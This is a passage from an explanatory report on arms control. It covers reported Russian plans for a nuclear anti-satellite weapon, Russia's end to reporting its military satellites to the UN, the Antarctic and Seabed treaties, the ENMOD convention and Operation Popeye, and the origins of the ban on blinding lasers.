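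In *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis (2026) points out that these reports do not preserve the wording intelligence analysts use to express probability. He finds three different claims in them: that Russia "could" launch the satellite, that Western services assume it intends to, and that it apparently plans to. It is also unclear whether the journalists saw the intelligence warnings or only heard about them. German officials would not confirm the story, although the government said it took the reports very seriously.

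Russia's embassy in Berlin called the claims "part of a propaganda campaign" and said Russia strictly observed the Outer Space Treaty. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said there was too much "allegedly possible" in the reports to take them seriously.

If the reports are right, the weapon would target other satellites, unlike the orbiting bombs of the 1960s, so the old comparison with missiles aimed at cities no longer settles whether a state would want a nuclear weapon in orbit. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) says Russia's interest in anti-satellite weapons comes from wanting to keep its nuclear deterrent credible, and describes destroying American satellites as part of Russia's plans for nuclear war. Western armed forces also depend on satellites more than Russia's do.

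Estimates of the damage vary widely. Meduza reports that about a third of all satellites in low orbit would be disabled within hours or days, with more damage to follow, while a Taiwanese news report cites research that puts the loss at nearly 98% within a week. William Alberque, a former NATO official, told Cook that the explosion would probably also destroy Russia's own satellites and those of its allies, including China.

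It is less clear why Russia would need to keep the weapon in orbit. A missile launched from the ground can detonate a warhead in space within minutes, as the Starfish Prime test showed in 1962. A satellite would already be in place when a crisis began, and American intelligence believes there would be almost no effective way to counter it once in orbit. It could also serve as a standing threat. But if others discovered the weapon, Russia would be seen to have broken a treaty, while a missile on the ground breaks no treaty until someone uses it.

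### Russia stops reporting its military satellites

Russia has also withdrawn from a practice that made its activity in space easier to follow. The 1974 Registration Convention requires its parties to give the UN the launch date and place, basic orbit and general function of each object they put in space. It makes no exception for military satellites. The Soviet Union had been reporting launches voluntarily since the 1960s and ratified the convention in 1978.

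Russia has stated in documents filed with the UN that it will no longer provide information about satellites run by its defence ministry. The astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell, who tracks satellites, drew attention to the change in early December 2026. The Taiwanese report *俄羅斯終止向聯合國通報軍用衛星 撕毀半世紀太空公約* (林, 2026) dates the filing to late August. The first satellite left out was Kosmos-2600, which Russia launched on 5 February. Russia's report for February lists only a weather satellite, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Ends 60-Year Practice of Reporting Military Satellites to UN* (2026). McDowell found no Russian reports in the UN database for March onward, according to BlackSeaNews' *Россия прекратила информировать ООН о военных спутниках после информации о скором запуске*.

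Russia cites a domestic law of July 2025 as its legal basis. The law mainly requires private satellite operators to report their launches to Roscosmos, the state space corporation, but it exempts satellites run by the defence ministry, according to TASS's *Private space operators obliged to report launches to Roscosmos*. McDowell regards the new practice as a violation of the convention, though Russia has not acknowledged any violation. The domestic law is a weak defence because, under the general law of treaties, a state cannot use its own legislation to justify breaching a treaty.

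There is little evidence linking the change to Sputnik-S, despite the timing. Russia passed the law more than a year before the German reports, and it covers all defence ministry satellites. The change also removes less information than it might seem to. In a filing in the United Nations (2025) register, Russia described the function of the military satellite Cosmos-2589 only as assignments for the defence ministry, and reported an orbit whose lowest point was 426 kilometres below the Earth's surface. This cannot have been the satellite's working orbit and presumably described a stage of its ascent.

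Other states can still detect a launch and follow the satellite by radar and telescope. McDowell notes that leaving a satellite out of the reports now identifies it as military. Outsiders lose its official name and stated purpose, which they could have compared with its behaviour. If Russia had wanted to hide a warhead, it could always have entered a false or empty description. The decision still matters as a sign of how Russia treats its obligations in space. The convention required very little of it, and McDowell told Gohd (2026), in *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites*, that the decision was "a very clear statement that they don't want to play anymore".

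### What would a launch show?

If Russia launched a satellite in the coming weeks and Western governments identified it as Sputnik-S, the launch alone would not prove a breach of Article IV. A breach depends on what the satellite carries, and no treaty sets out a way to check. Russia would presumably deny that a warhead was on board. Other governments would then have to decide whether to trust American and German intelligence, and Russia could veto any finding by the Security Council.

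If good evidence of a warhead emerged, it would reveal the first known violation of the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, by one of the two states that did most to write it. That would be strong evidence that Article IV cannot restrain a major power once it has decided it wants such weapons. It would also put pressure on the United States and China to respond in kind or to build weapons that could destroy such satellites, a step the German armed forces' cyber command has already suggested.

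A launch would be much weaker evidence about the previous sixty years. For most of that time nobody had a strong military reason to put a nuclear weapon in orbit, so the ban had little to prevent. It may still have helped by sparing each side the worry that the other was about to try, and by giving governments a settled rule to invoke when suspicions arose. A breach in 2026 would not show that the ban never had these benefits.

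Russia's conduct so far is mixed evidence that the ban is holding. The treaty allows any party to leave on one year's notice, and Russia has not given notice. It claims to be complying, which suggests that it still expects to be worse off if caught violating the treaty. If Sputnik-S exists and has been near Moscow for years, Article IV may be part of the reason Russia has not launched it. But the danger to Russia's own satellites and China's would be enough to explain this, and Sputnik-S may not have been ready.

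If the winter passed without a launch, the lesson would be equally unclear. Russia may never have planned to launch, or it may have changed its mind because the plan became public. Alberque thinks Germany voiced its suspicions openly to dissuade Russia. The United States, Russia and China have recently agreed to hold talks on nuclear risk, and Cotterell suggests using the talks to discuss how states could verify what a satellite carries.

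## How were Antarctica and the seabed closed to weapons?

In 1959 twelve governments agreed to keep all military activity out of Antarctica. The much narrower 1971 Seabed Treaty banned nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from the ocean floor beyond a coastal zone 12 nautical miles wide. Inspectors may enter any Antarctic station at any time, but the Seabed Treaty only lets states observe activities on the seabed.

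Nobody is publicly known to have broken either ban, but in May 2026 German broadcasters reported that Russia may have spent years developing nuclear missiles to launch from the sea floor.

### Rival claims before 1959

By the 1940s, Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom claimed parts of Antarctica. The Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlapped on the Antarctic Peninsula, the arm of land nearest South America. Britain relied on discovery and occupation, while Argentina and Chile also invoked rights inherited from Spain, including those based on a papal bull of 1493 (Szpak, 2025, *Antarctic Security and Adequacy of Legal Regulations*).

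Argentina, Britain and Chile had rival claims, and they built huts and sent warships because occupying land helped a claim. In 1948 Argentina sent two cruisers and six destroyers south, and Britain sent a cruiser. From 1949 the three governments promised each year not to send warships beyond 60° south except on routine visits, but confrontations continued on land. In February 1952 Argentine sailors at Hope Bay fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party that was coming ashore to rebuild a base. The British withdrew to their ship, and the governor of the Falkland Islands soon arrived with a warship and marines to make sure they could land. A year later British marines pulled down Argentine and Chilean huts on Deception Island and arrested two Argentines.

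The two superpowers made no claims but reserved the right to make them. The United States sent 13 ships and about 4,700 men on a naval expedition in 1946–47, and in 1950 the Soviet Union announced that it would not recognise any settlement made without it.

Scientific research gave the countries active in Antarctica a reason to cooperate. During the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research programme, twelve countries ran stations there on the informal understanding that this work would not affect anyone's territorial claim. The Soviet Union then made clear that its scientists would stay. In May 1958 President Eisenhower invited the other eleven countries to negotiate a treaty. All twelve signed it in Washington on 1 December 1959.

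### What did the Antarctic Treaty trade?

The treaty did not settle who owns Antarctica. Under Article IV of *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations, 1961), claimants keep their claims and other states may still reject them. No state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim. States therefore lost their main reason to build huts on disputed land or tear down a rival's.

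Article I of the Antarctic Treaty reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and forbids military bases, manoeuvres and the testing of any weapon. Article V forbids nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. The United States had wanted to leave room for peaceful nuclear explosions, but Argentina and other southern states pressed for a complete ban. These articles also made the freeze on territorial claims easier to accept. According to *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, published by CSIS, a research institute in Washington, the claimants could not govern the land they claimed and did not want anyone to use it to threaten their home territory.

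The ban still allows armed forces to work in Antarctica if they support science or another peaceful purpose, and many countries rely on military ships and aircraft to supply their stations. Nuclear power is also allowed, and the US Navy ran a small reactor at McMurdo Station from 1962 to 1972. The treaty covers everything south of 60° south but does not affect rights on the high seas, so warships may still sail there.

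Article VII gives only the consultative parties, the members with a vote at treaty meetings, "complete freedom of access at any time" to all areas, stations and equipment, and to ships and aircraft when they load or unload. They may also observe from the air. A country that joined later becomes a consultative party by doing substantial research in Antarctica and winning the agreement of the existing group. Of the 58 parties that the Congressional Research Service counts in *U.S. Research Vessels and Scientific Leadership in Antarctica*, 29 are now consultative parties.

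The American negotiators saw Antarctica as a place to get the Soviet Union used to inspection. Their leader, Herman Phleger, told the Senate that the arrangement would give "practical experience" for agreements on nuclear tests and surprise attack. The Soviet Union probably found inspection easier to accept in Antarctica than at home, because its stations there held few secrets.

### What have inspectors found?

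New Zealand made the first inspection in 1963, when it visited two American stations. The United States visited Soviet stations the following year. CSIS counts 60 inspections up to February 2020, or about one a year. One inspection can cover many sites, and Britain's eight covered 138. China has carried out two inspections. Argentina and Chile have made all of theirs within the areas they claim.

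No known published report has found a weapons site or a military base. In January and February 2020, an American team visited South Korean, Italian and Chinese stations after giving them about 36 hours' notice as a courtesy. It found military personnel at the South Korean and Italian stations, which the treaty allows, but no weapons or military equipment. Australian inspectors also found every site they visited that season compliant, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020*.

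These results are stronger evidence for some stations than for others. Before the Australian tour, nobody had inspected Russia's Molodezhnaya station on the ground since 1983. In January 2026 the United States carried out its first inspection in six years, at sites that included Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations. The treaty meeting in May welcomed the US report, according to the *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

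Inspectors now spend much of their time on environmental matters such as fuel and waste, and the states they visit are less willing to answer for findings on these matters. *Failing to learn from inspections*, a 2015 editorial in *Antarctic Science*, describes a meeting at which nine countries proposed follow-up to ten years of inspection reports. Some governments objected that having to report back would infringe their sovereignty, and the meeting agreed to little more than building a searchable archive of the reports.

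The treaty also requires each party to announce its expeditions, stations and military personnel in advance, but compliance with this requirement is much worse. According to CSIS, only 10 of the 29 consultative parties filed an annual report in each of the ten years before the 2023 meeting. China filed none between 2017 and 2022. Almost no country reports its military personnel and equipment properly.

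### Stations with two uses

Current suspicions mostly concern satellite equipment. Satellite navigation systems need ground stations at known positions to correct their errors, and the corrected signal can guide missiles as well as ships. The Soufan Center (2026), an American security research group, cites a report that four of China's Antarctic stations can serve as ground stations for BeiDou, China's equivalent of GPS.

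Szpak, drawing on the political scientist Anne-Marie Brady, writes that Chinese army specialists helped build a pier and a radar at Zhongshan Station in 2007–08. People in China discussed this publicly, but the government left it out of its reports under the Antarctic Treaty. Sending the specialists may have been lawful, since their work could have been peaceful, but the treaty required China to declare them.

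Claims about what the equipment is for are less certain. CSIS wrote in 2023 that China's Qinling station, which opened the following year, might be able to intercept signals from Australia and New Zealand. CSIS inferred this from the station's position and equipment, and no evidence of interception has been published. Alexander Gray, a former White House official, told the newsletter China Decoded that the US administration believed China was militarising bases in Antarctica and had undeclared military staff there, but the newsletter notes that he offered no evidence.

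Inspections can't easily settle such questions, because a visitor can see whether a station has guns but not who uses the data from its antenna. Similar doubts apply to other countries, since the American, Russian and European navigation systems also use ground equipment in Antarctica. A ban on everything with a possible military use would rule out much of the research that the treaty protects.

China and Russia are both expanding their presence in Antarctica. CSIS's *What Can the United States Do to Counter Growing Chinese and Russian Influence in Antarctica?* describes a proposed sixth Chinese station and Russian plans to reopen the old Russkaya station and build an airfield. Both projects are in Marie Byrd Land, a large sector that no state claims. New stations are lawful, and under Article IV they cannot support a territorial claim while the treaty lasts, but they would leave both countries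 better placed if the treaty collapsed.

### The ban on mining

The 1959 Antarctic Treaty did not mention minerals. In 1988 its members finished a separate convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions. All members of a new commission would have had to agree before an area could open to mining, and each project would then have needed approval. Nineteen states signed the convention, but it could not enter into force unless all seven states with territorial claims in Antarctica ratified it.

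In 1989 France and Australia announced that they would not join the convention. Environmental groups had campaigned against it, and two oil spills that year strengthened their case. An Argentine supply ship ran aground off the Antarctic Peninsula in January, and the tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef in Alaska in March. Some Australian ministers also disliked giving up royalties from land that Australia claimed.

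The convention failed because two claimants refused to join it, and in 1991 the parties agreed on the Madrid Protocol instead. Its Article 7 forbids any activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research. No mine had opened, and nobody had found a deposit that would have been profitable to mine, so no company or government had an Antarctic mining business to lose.

The mining ban has no end date, though people often say it expires in 2048. Until that year, every consultative party must agree to any change. From 2048, fifty years after the protocol entered into force, any one of them can call a conference to review it. Lifting the ban would still require a binding set of rules on mining, and all 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991 would have to ratify the change, so France or Australia could block mining again.

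The United States insisted on a clause that weakens the protocol. If a conference votes to lift the ban but the change has not taken effect within three years, a state can leave the protocol on two years' notice. The Warsaw research institute OSW writes in *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026) that China may turn to Antarctic minerals after 2048, although its main economic interest there today is fishing.

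### How did the seabed treaty become so narrow?

In August 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed reserving the ocean floor for peaceful purposes. Engineers were learning to work at greater depths, and governments feared that countries would scramble for minerals and put missiles there.

On 18 March 1969 the Soviet Union submitted a draft that would have banned all military use of the seabed more than 12 miles from shore. Two months later the United States submitted a draft that would have banned only weapons of mass destruction, but starting three miles from shore. The main obstacle to the Soviet version was the network of underwater microphones the US Navy had fixed to the ocean floor to listen for Soviet submarines. The United States regarded such systems as essential to its defence, according to *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, a history on the website of the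 Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

The two sides reversed their usual positions on verification. The Soviet Union proposed opening all seabed installations to states that opened theirs in return. The United States objected that rules written for the Moon would not suit a seabed full of national claims and commercial activity. It also argued that inspection was less necessary for a ban limited to nuclear weapons, because any launching site would be large and hard to build in secret, and a state would gain little by cheating with only one or two weapons.

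In October 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union compromised on a joint draft of the seabed treaty. It banned only weapons of mass destruction, as the United States wished, and applied beyond a 12-mile coastal zone, as in the Soviet draft. The UN General Assembly approved a revised text in December 1970 by 104 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. France abstained and has never joined the treaty, while China joined in 1991. The parties promised to keep negotiating on further measures for the seabed, but no second treaty followed.

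Smaller states doubted that they could detect a violation. Under Article III of the *Seabed Treaty Text* (1971), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), any party may observe what others do on the seabed beyond the zone, provided it does not interfere, and may ask another state for help. If it still has doubts, it must consult the state responsible, and the two cooperate on further steps, including any inspection they agree on. The last resort is the UN Security Council, where Russia and the United States each have a veto.

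### What remains lawful under the sea?

The treaty bans nuclear weapons fixed to the seabed, and structures "specifically designed" to store, test or launch them. It does not restrict submarines that carry nuclear missiles. The United States held that a submarine resting on the bottom still counts as a ship, but that a nuclear-armed vehicle that could only crawl along the bottom would be banned. The treaty also allows conventional mines and listening devices. ICIJ reports in *Russia secretly acquired Western technology to protect its nuclear submarine fleet* that Russia is building a chain of seabed sensors called Harmony to protect its missile submarines in the Arctic, partly with Western equipment bought through a company in Cyprus.

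The treaty also allows a coastal state to put nuclear weapons on the seabed inside its own 12-mile zone, and gives nobody a right to observe there. Until it expired, START I closed this gap for the United States and Russia by banning missile launchers anywhere on the seabed, including in inland waters.

This gap matters for the reports about Russia. On 21 May 2026 the German broadcasters WDR and NDR described a secret Russian project called Skif, or "Scythian". According to their NATO sources, it uses a modified Sineva submarine missile, which would wait in a silo or container several hundred metres underwater until launched by remote control. The sources believe Russia tested the missile several years ago. They suspect the *Zvezdochka*, a transport ship based at Severodvinsk on the White Sea, is involved in placing the silos, possibly with the special-purpose submarine *Sarov*.

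Little of this is documented, though the ship exists and has the cranes for such work. In 2017 Viktor Bondarev, a former head of Russia's aerospace forces, told a Russian news agency that seabed-based Skif missiles were part of the Russian arsenal. According to bb.lv's *NATO Suspects Russia May Be Placing Nuclear Missiles on the Ocean Floor* (2026), NATO and the Russian defence ministry declined to comment, and the Russian embassy in Berlin said it had no information. Nobody outside Russia has shown that a missile is in place, and the project may not have gone beyond the design stage.

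Even a deployed missile might be lawful. *The secret Russian project Scythia* (2026), on the Bulgarian news site Fakti, says the suspected sites are in Russian waters, where the ban does not apply to Russia. Placing the same missile in the open Barents Sea would breach the treaty.

### A contested continent and an unwanted sea floor

The military case for missiles on the seabed was weak in 1971, because submarines could already hide missiles at sea and move them. A Pentagon study in 1980 still considered a missile silo anchored to the sea floor. It would have been cheap and hard to destroy, but the Navy would have struggled to send it orders, or even to test it, without revealing where it was. The United States apparently did not pursue the idea. These problems would explain that decision even without the treaty, so more than fifty years of mostly empty seabed would be poor evidence that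 the ban restrained anyone. Russia's reported choice of its own waters could reflect respect for the 12-mile line, or simply that silos near home are easier to guard and maintain.

There was more to change in Antarctica than on the seabed, where countries had no comparable dispute. In the twelve years before the Antarctic Treaty, three of its signatories had sent warships or armed men to the same stretch of coast, and their claims still overlap. In 1982 two of them, Argentina and Britain, fought a war over the Falkland Islands that killed more than 900 people, but the fighting stayed north of 60° south and both countries remained in the treaty. Antarctica's small military value helped keep the peace, though it had not prevented the shooting at Hope Bay. The freeze on claims probably helped as much as the ban on weapons.

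## What did the ban on environmental warfare prevent?

The scandal over American rainmaking during the Vietnam War helped bring about the 1977 Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD). The convention forbids its parties to use natural processes as weapons against each other if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. It would probably not have stopped the rainmaking, whose effects were small and brief.

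No party is known to have made a formal complaint under the convention, and its members last met to review it in 1992. It does not restrict research, and when diplomats wrote it, no state could do most of what it forbids.

### Rain over the Ho Chi Minh Trail

In 1966 the Pentagon's research office proposed seeding clouds over the roads through Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the south. Aircraft would drop burning cartridges that released particles of silver iodide and lead iodide into the rising air inside a cloud. The particles make very cold water droplets freeze, which releases heat. The warmed air rises faster and draws in moist air from below, so the cloud grows, and rain falls when it collapses. In a trial that October, crews seeded clouds 56 times, and more than 85 per cent of the clouds reacted as hoped.

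The full operation, best known by its code name, Popeye, began on 20 March 1967. It was meant to lengthen the rainy season, turning roads to mud, causing landslides and washing out river crossings. Crews flew 2,602 missions and dropped 47,409 cartridges, at a cost of about $3.6 million a year, according to the U.S. Senate's *Weather Modification* (1974), the record of two hearings. The crews reported the flights as ordinary reconnaissance.

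The results of the cloud seeding were doubtful. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that it had raised rainfall in limited areas by up to 30 per cent, but there were too few weather stations on the ground to check this. Sensors in eastern Laos detected more than 9,000 enemy supply movements a week at the beginning of April 1971 and fewer than 900 by the end of June, but the monsoon made those roads nearly impassable by then every year. Two of the sharpest weekly drops in traffic came that June, one in the busiest week of seeding and the other during a typhoon.

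Historic Wings (2013), an aviation history site, calls the programme an extraordinary success. Lieutenant Colonel Ed Soyster, the officer who briefed the senators, called its results "limited and unverifiable". Dennis Doolin, a Pentagon official responsible for East Asia, said that if he had been underneath, he could not have told 21 inches of rain from 23.

The newspaper columnist Jack Anderson revealed the rainmaking in March 1971. Two members of Congress then wrote to officials for ten months without result, according to Science for the People's *Weather Modification and War*. In April 1972 the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, told a Senate committee that the United States had never done this over North Vietnam. The *New York Times* published a fuller account on 3 July, and the last mission flew two days later. The seeding season normally ran until November, so publicity probably ended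 the programme, five years before the treaty opened for signature.

In January 1974 Laird wrote to the committee's chairman to correct his own testimony, because he had just learned that crews had seeded clouds over North Vietnam in 1967 and 1968. More than 1,400 people had been cleared to know about Popeye, but the Pentagon had not told the US arms control agency or the government of Thailand, where the aircraft were based. Doolin first heard of Popeye from Anderson's column. He and Soyster briefed two senators in secret in March, and the committee published the transcript in May.

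### From Pell's resolution to a treaty

Senator Claiborne Pell, who chaired the hearings, wanted a much broader ban than the one states eventually adopted. In July 1973 the Senate passed his resolution by 82 votes to 10. It asked the government to seek a treaty banning any use of environmental modification as a weapon of war, and any research for that purpose. Pell's draft treaty covered weather, climate, earthquakes and ocean currents. He said rainmaking worried him less than what might come after it, such as a way to create a hurricane and aim it.

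Howard Taubenfeld, a law professor, told the senators that Pell's draft was both too broad and too narrow. It would have stopped armies from clearing fog off a battlefield, and he thought dropping rain on civilians was more humane than dropping bombs on them. A ban on military research would also have been hard to apply, because Soviet soldiers fired the shells that protected crops from hail, and the American armed forces lent aircraft for drought relief. The draft was too narrow because it ignored peaceful projects that might ruin a neighbouring country's weather, which Taubenfeld considered the greater danger. He still thought it was a good time to negotiate, since no country could yet change the weather on a large scale and none would want another country to gain that ability.

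American officials disagreed about how much to give up. Henry Kissinger, in *Possible International Restraints on Environmental Warfare*, a 1974 memorandum to President Ford, set out the positions:

- The Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred no restraints but could accept the defense secretary's proposal.
- The defense secretary's office would ban only techniques with long-lasting, widespread or severe effects, which left the armed forces free to make rain and fog.
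- The State Department and the arms control agency would also ban rain and fog as weapons.

No agency wanted limits on research. Kissinger thought the military case for keeping rain and fog modification was weak, but he recommended the defense secretary's version for the opening talks, and Ford approved it. One argument for that version was that other states might not be able to detect rainmaking on a battlefield. Kissinger warned that critics would accuse the United States of offering to ban everything "except the things we know how to do and have done".

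President Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed in July 1974 to hold talks on environmental warfare. In August, before the talks began, Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko proposed that the UN General Assembly consider a ban. The Ford administration tried to delay this until the two governments had met, according to the website Weather Modification History. The Soviet draft would have forbidden states even to develop such weapons.

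After three rounds of talks, the two governments submitted identical drafts in August 1975 to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1975), the negotiating body in Geneva. The drafts left out the Soviet proposal to ban development and kept the Pentagon's limit on effects.

Several governments wanted to remove or clarify that limit. Mexico's delegate, Alfonso García Robles, objected that a ban on only the worst environmental warfare would make the rest look lawful. In a statement in the Ford Library, the United States answered that the convention absolutely prohibited states from causing catastrophes as a means of attack, and that there could "simply be no dispute on this point". This did not address Mexico's objection, which was about attacks short of a catastrophe.

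The General Assembly approved the convention with the limit intact on 10 December 1976, by 96 votes to 8 with 30 abstentions. This was much less support than it had given the Seabed Treaty six years earlier. Mexico voted against the convention and has never joined it. The convention entered into force in October 1978 and now has 78 parties, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*. Another 16 states have signed without ratifying. The United States, Russia, China and Britain are parties, but France is not.

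### How would a complaint work?

Under Article V, a party that suspects a violation can first consult the state concerned. It can also ask the UN Secretary-General to convene a consultative committee of experts. No state can veto this request, and the Secretary-General must convene the committee within a month. Any party may appoint an expert to it. The experts establish facts and give their views, but they do not vote on matters of substance, so their report may simply record a disagreement.

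A party that believes another has broken the convention can complain to the Security Council, and all parties must cooperate with any investigation the Council opens. The Council's five permanent members each have a veto, which protects them and their allies. France has one even though it never joined the convention.

At the first review conference, in 1984, the parties noted with satisfaction that none of them had needed the complaints provisions, according to a conference report in the legal database vLex. No party is known to have used them since. This could mean that nobody has broken the convention, but several later disputes suggest its terms also make it hard to invoke.

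### Oil fires, herbicides and floods

In early 1991 Iraqi troops retreating from Kuwait set fire to more than 600 oil wells and released crude oil into the Persian Gulf. The smoke darkened the sky and cooled the ground beneath it, although predictions of a wider effect on the climate did not come true. Kuwait was a party to ENMOD, but Iraq had signed without ratifying, so the convention did not bind it.

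Even if Iraq had joined, lawyers would have disagreed about whether it had broken the convention. ENMOD covers the deliberate manipulation of natural processes, and burning an oil well looks more like ordinary destruction that also pollutes the environment. The Security Council held Iraq liable for the damage on the simpler ground that its invasion of Kuwait was unlawful. A UN commission later awarded Kuwait and other claimants about $52 billion, including some $5 billion for environmental damage.

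ENMOD's second review conference, in September 1992, addressed herbicides, a weapon that armies already had. American aircraft had sprayed more than 70 million litres over South Vietnam between 1962 and 1971 to strip forests and destroy crops. The conference declared that ENMOD prohibits the hostile use of herbicides if it upsets the ecological balance of a region and so has widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. The ban does not cover smaller-scale spraying, for example around a military base.

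Dams raise a similar problem to oil wells. In June 2023 the Kakhovka dam in southern Ukraine collapsed while Russian forces controlled it, flooding towns downstream and emptying one of Europe's largest reservoirs. Ukraine accused Russia of blowing it up, which Russia denied. Both countries are parties to ENMOD, but Ukraine is not known to have asked for the committee of experts. It could rely instead on a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that specifically protects dams, and Russia could have vetoed any action by the Security Council. The committee might still have helped establish what caused the collapse.

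In 2025 a Pakistani minister accused India of using water as a weapon after releases from Indian dams added to floods in Punjab. Both countries are parties to the ban, but to prove a violation, Pakistan would have had to show that India meant to cause harm and was not just emptying full reservoirs during a heavy monsoon.

Accusations about the weather itself are even harder to prove. After floods in the Indian state of Assam in 2018, the state's finance minister warned about Sky River, a Chinese project to capture moisture over the Tibetan Plateau and turn it into rain. China plans to extend its rainmaking to an area about 1.7 times the size of India, according to *Why the atmosphere could become the next geopolitical battleground* (Razdan, 2026). Nobody has shown that Chinese cloud seeding caused the floods. The effects of American seeding over Laos usually lasted about half an hour, and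 six hours at most, so Chinese seeding is unlikely to have affected the weather as far away as Assam.

In the same year, an Iranian general accused Israel of stealing Iran's clouds, and the head of Iran's weather forecasting service contradicted him. Neither country is a party to ENMOD. Mandala Projects' *Rain-Making, International Disputes, and Creation of an Event Registry* points out that a government may seed clouds to relieve a drought while its neighbour, in the same drought, believes its rain has been stolen. ENMOD permits peaceful weather modification, so the neighbour would have to prove hostile intent as well as harm.

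### Attempts at revival

Thirty-five parties attended the convention's 1984 review conference, and the last one was held in 1992. If ten years pass without a conference, the convention requires the UN Secretary-General to ask the parties whether to hold another, and to convene it if ten of them agree. When the UN last asked, in the early 2010s, fewer than ten agreed.

Interest has recently grown a little. Murphy and Obregón Gieseken (2026) report in *ENMOD*, an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, that Nigeria and the member states of the European Union pledged in October 2024 to consider joining the ENMOD treaty. Many EU countries already belong, so the pledge matters mainly for the others, such as France. Murphy and Obregón Gieseken argue that more states should join, and note that any party can ask for the committee of experts without waiting for a review conference. No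 date has been set for a third review conference.

### Did the treaty stop a weapons programme?

There is little evidence that ENMOD stopped a line of military research before anyone had a usable weapon. The treaty does not forbid research, and the United States was not pursuing the most alarming projects even before the treaty existed. In March 1974 Colonel Albert Kaehn, a Pentagon research officer, told Pell that the armed forces were studying two kinds of fog and one kind of cloud, and were not working on creating typhoons or earthquakes or on melting the Greenland ice cap.

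A civilian American programme to weaken hurricanes by seeding them ended in 1983 for scientific reasons. Researchers had found that hurricanes contain too little supercooled water for seeding to work. Military interest in controlling the weather continued after the treaty, and in 1996 a group of US Air Force officers wrote a paper imagining that American forces could "own the weather" by 2025.

Kissinger's memorandum supports the opposite reading, that the treaty banned what nobody could do. Herbicides are the main exception, but here too the United States acted before the treaty. In April 1975 Ford renounced the first use of herbicides in war, except to clear vegetation in and around American bases.

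The ban could matter more if large-scale control of the weather or climate became practical. Kelkar (2026) writes in *Weather sovereignty* that the American and Chinese governments are beginning to treat changes to the atmosphere as a matter of national security. If a state learned to cause a drought in an enemy's territory, the victim would not have to start by negotiating a ban, because one would already be in place.

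The kind of rainmaking used over Laos in Operation Popeye is probably still lawful, yet no state is known to have tried it in war since 1972. The operation's poor results are enough to explain that.

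## How were blinding lasers banned, and has the ban held?

In October 1995 a conference in Vienna banned the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. These lasers were ready for production, whereas environmental weapons had been mostly hypothetical when states banned them. Six weeks before the Vienna ban, the US Army had ordered fifty rifle-mounted lasers that could burn out a human retina, and a Chinese company was advertising its own model.

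There is no confirmed case of an army using a blinding laser in battle since the ban. But armed forces have acquired dazzlers, which are lasers meant to blind people temporarily, and several governments have accused Chinese or Russian ships of aiming lasers at their crews. None of these incidents clearly broke the ban.

### What does a laser do to the eye?

A laser beam spreads very little, so it can still be dangerous hundreds of metres from its source. The eye focuses the beam onto a tiny spot on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, where the light may be about 100,000 times as intense as at the eye's surface. A strong pulse burns the retina faster than a person can blink. A burn near the centre of the retina destroys the sharp vision needed for reading and recognising faces, and surgeons cannot repair the damage.

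The most dangerous wavelengths run from about 400 to 1,400 nanometres. Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, explains that light in this range passes easily through the front of the eye to the retina. The range includes near-infrared light, which people cannot see, so a victim may have no warning.

A laser's blinding range depends on its power and on what the victim is looking through. The battlefield lasers of the early 1990s could permanently blind the naked eye at several hundred metres, or even a kilometre, according to Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. The range was several kilometres for someone using binoculars, because they gather more of the beam into the eye.

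Goggles offer only partial protection. A filter blocks particular wavelengths, but an attacker can use a laser that emits several at once or switches between them. A filter that blocked every dangerous wavelength would also block visible light, so the soldier wearing it could not see.

### From science fiction to the agenda

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, and American companies began developing laser weapons for the army a few years later. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare that using lasers against people was illegal. Most governments had never heard of such weapons and took them for science fiction, while the few interested in having them opposed the text. The conference only appealed to governments to take care when developing new weapons. But the proposal prompted the ICRC to search military journals, and it found that the research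 was real.

Some work on laser weapons was well advanced before the ban. Britain fitted a device called the Laser Dazzle Sight to warships in the early 1980s but later withdrew it. In 1988 US Army lawyers concluded that blinding an enemy soldier with a laser was lawful.

The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. The experts considered whether anyone was likely to manufacture the weapons at the first meeting, studied lasers and the eye at the second, and compared blindness with other war injuries at the third. At the fourth, 37 officials from 22 countries discussed the law. They disagreed about whether existing rules already prohibited blinding, but most wanted a new protocol to the CCW.

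The meetings also helped the ICRC answer the argument that it is better to blind a soldier than to kill him. Conventional weapons such as rifles kill only about a quarter of the people they wound, and about half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days. Many soldiers blinded by lasers would therefore have recovered if they had been wounded by conventional weapons instead. An army might also blind enemy soldiers and then shoot them, since blinded soldiers could no longer defend themselves.

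The ICRC now had evidence and a legal form for the ban, but no negotiation where it could propose one. It had drafted a resolution for another Red Cross conference in 1991, but the organisers suspended the conference before delegates could discuss the text. The opportunity came from the campaign against landmines. In 1993 France asked for a review of the CCW, mainly so that states could tighten its landmine rules. Sweden pressed the other governments until they agreed to let the preparatory meetings consider new protocols as well.

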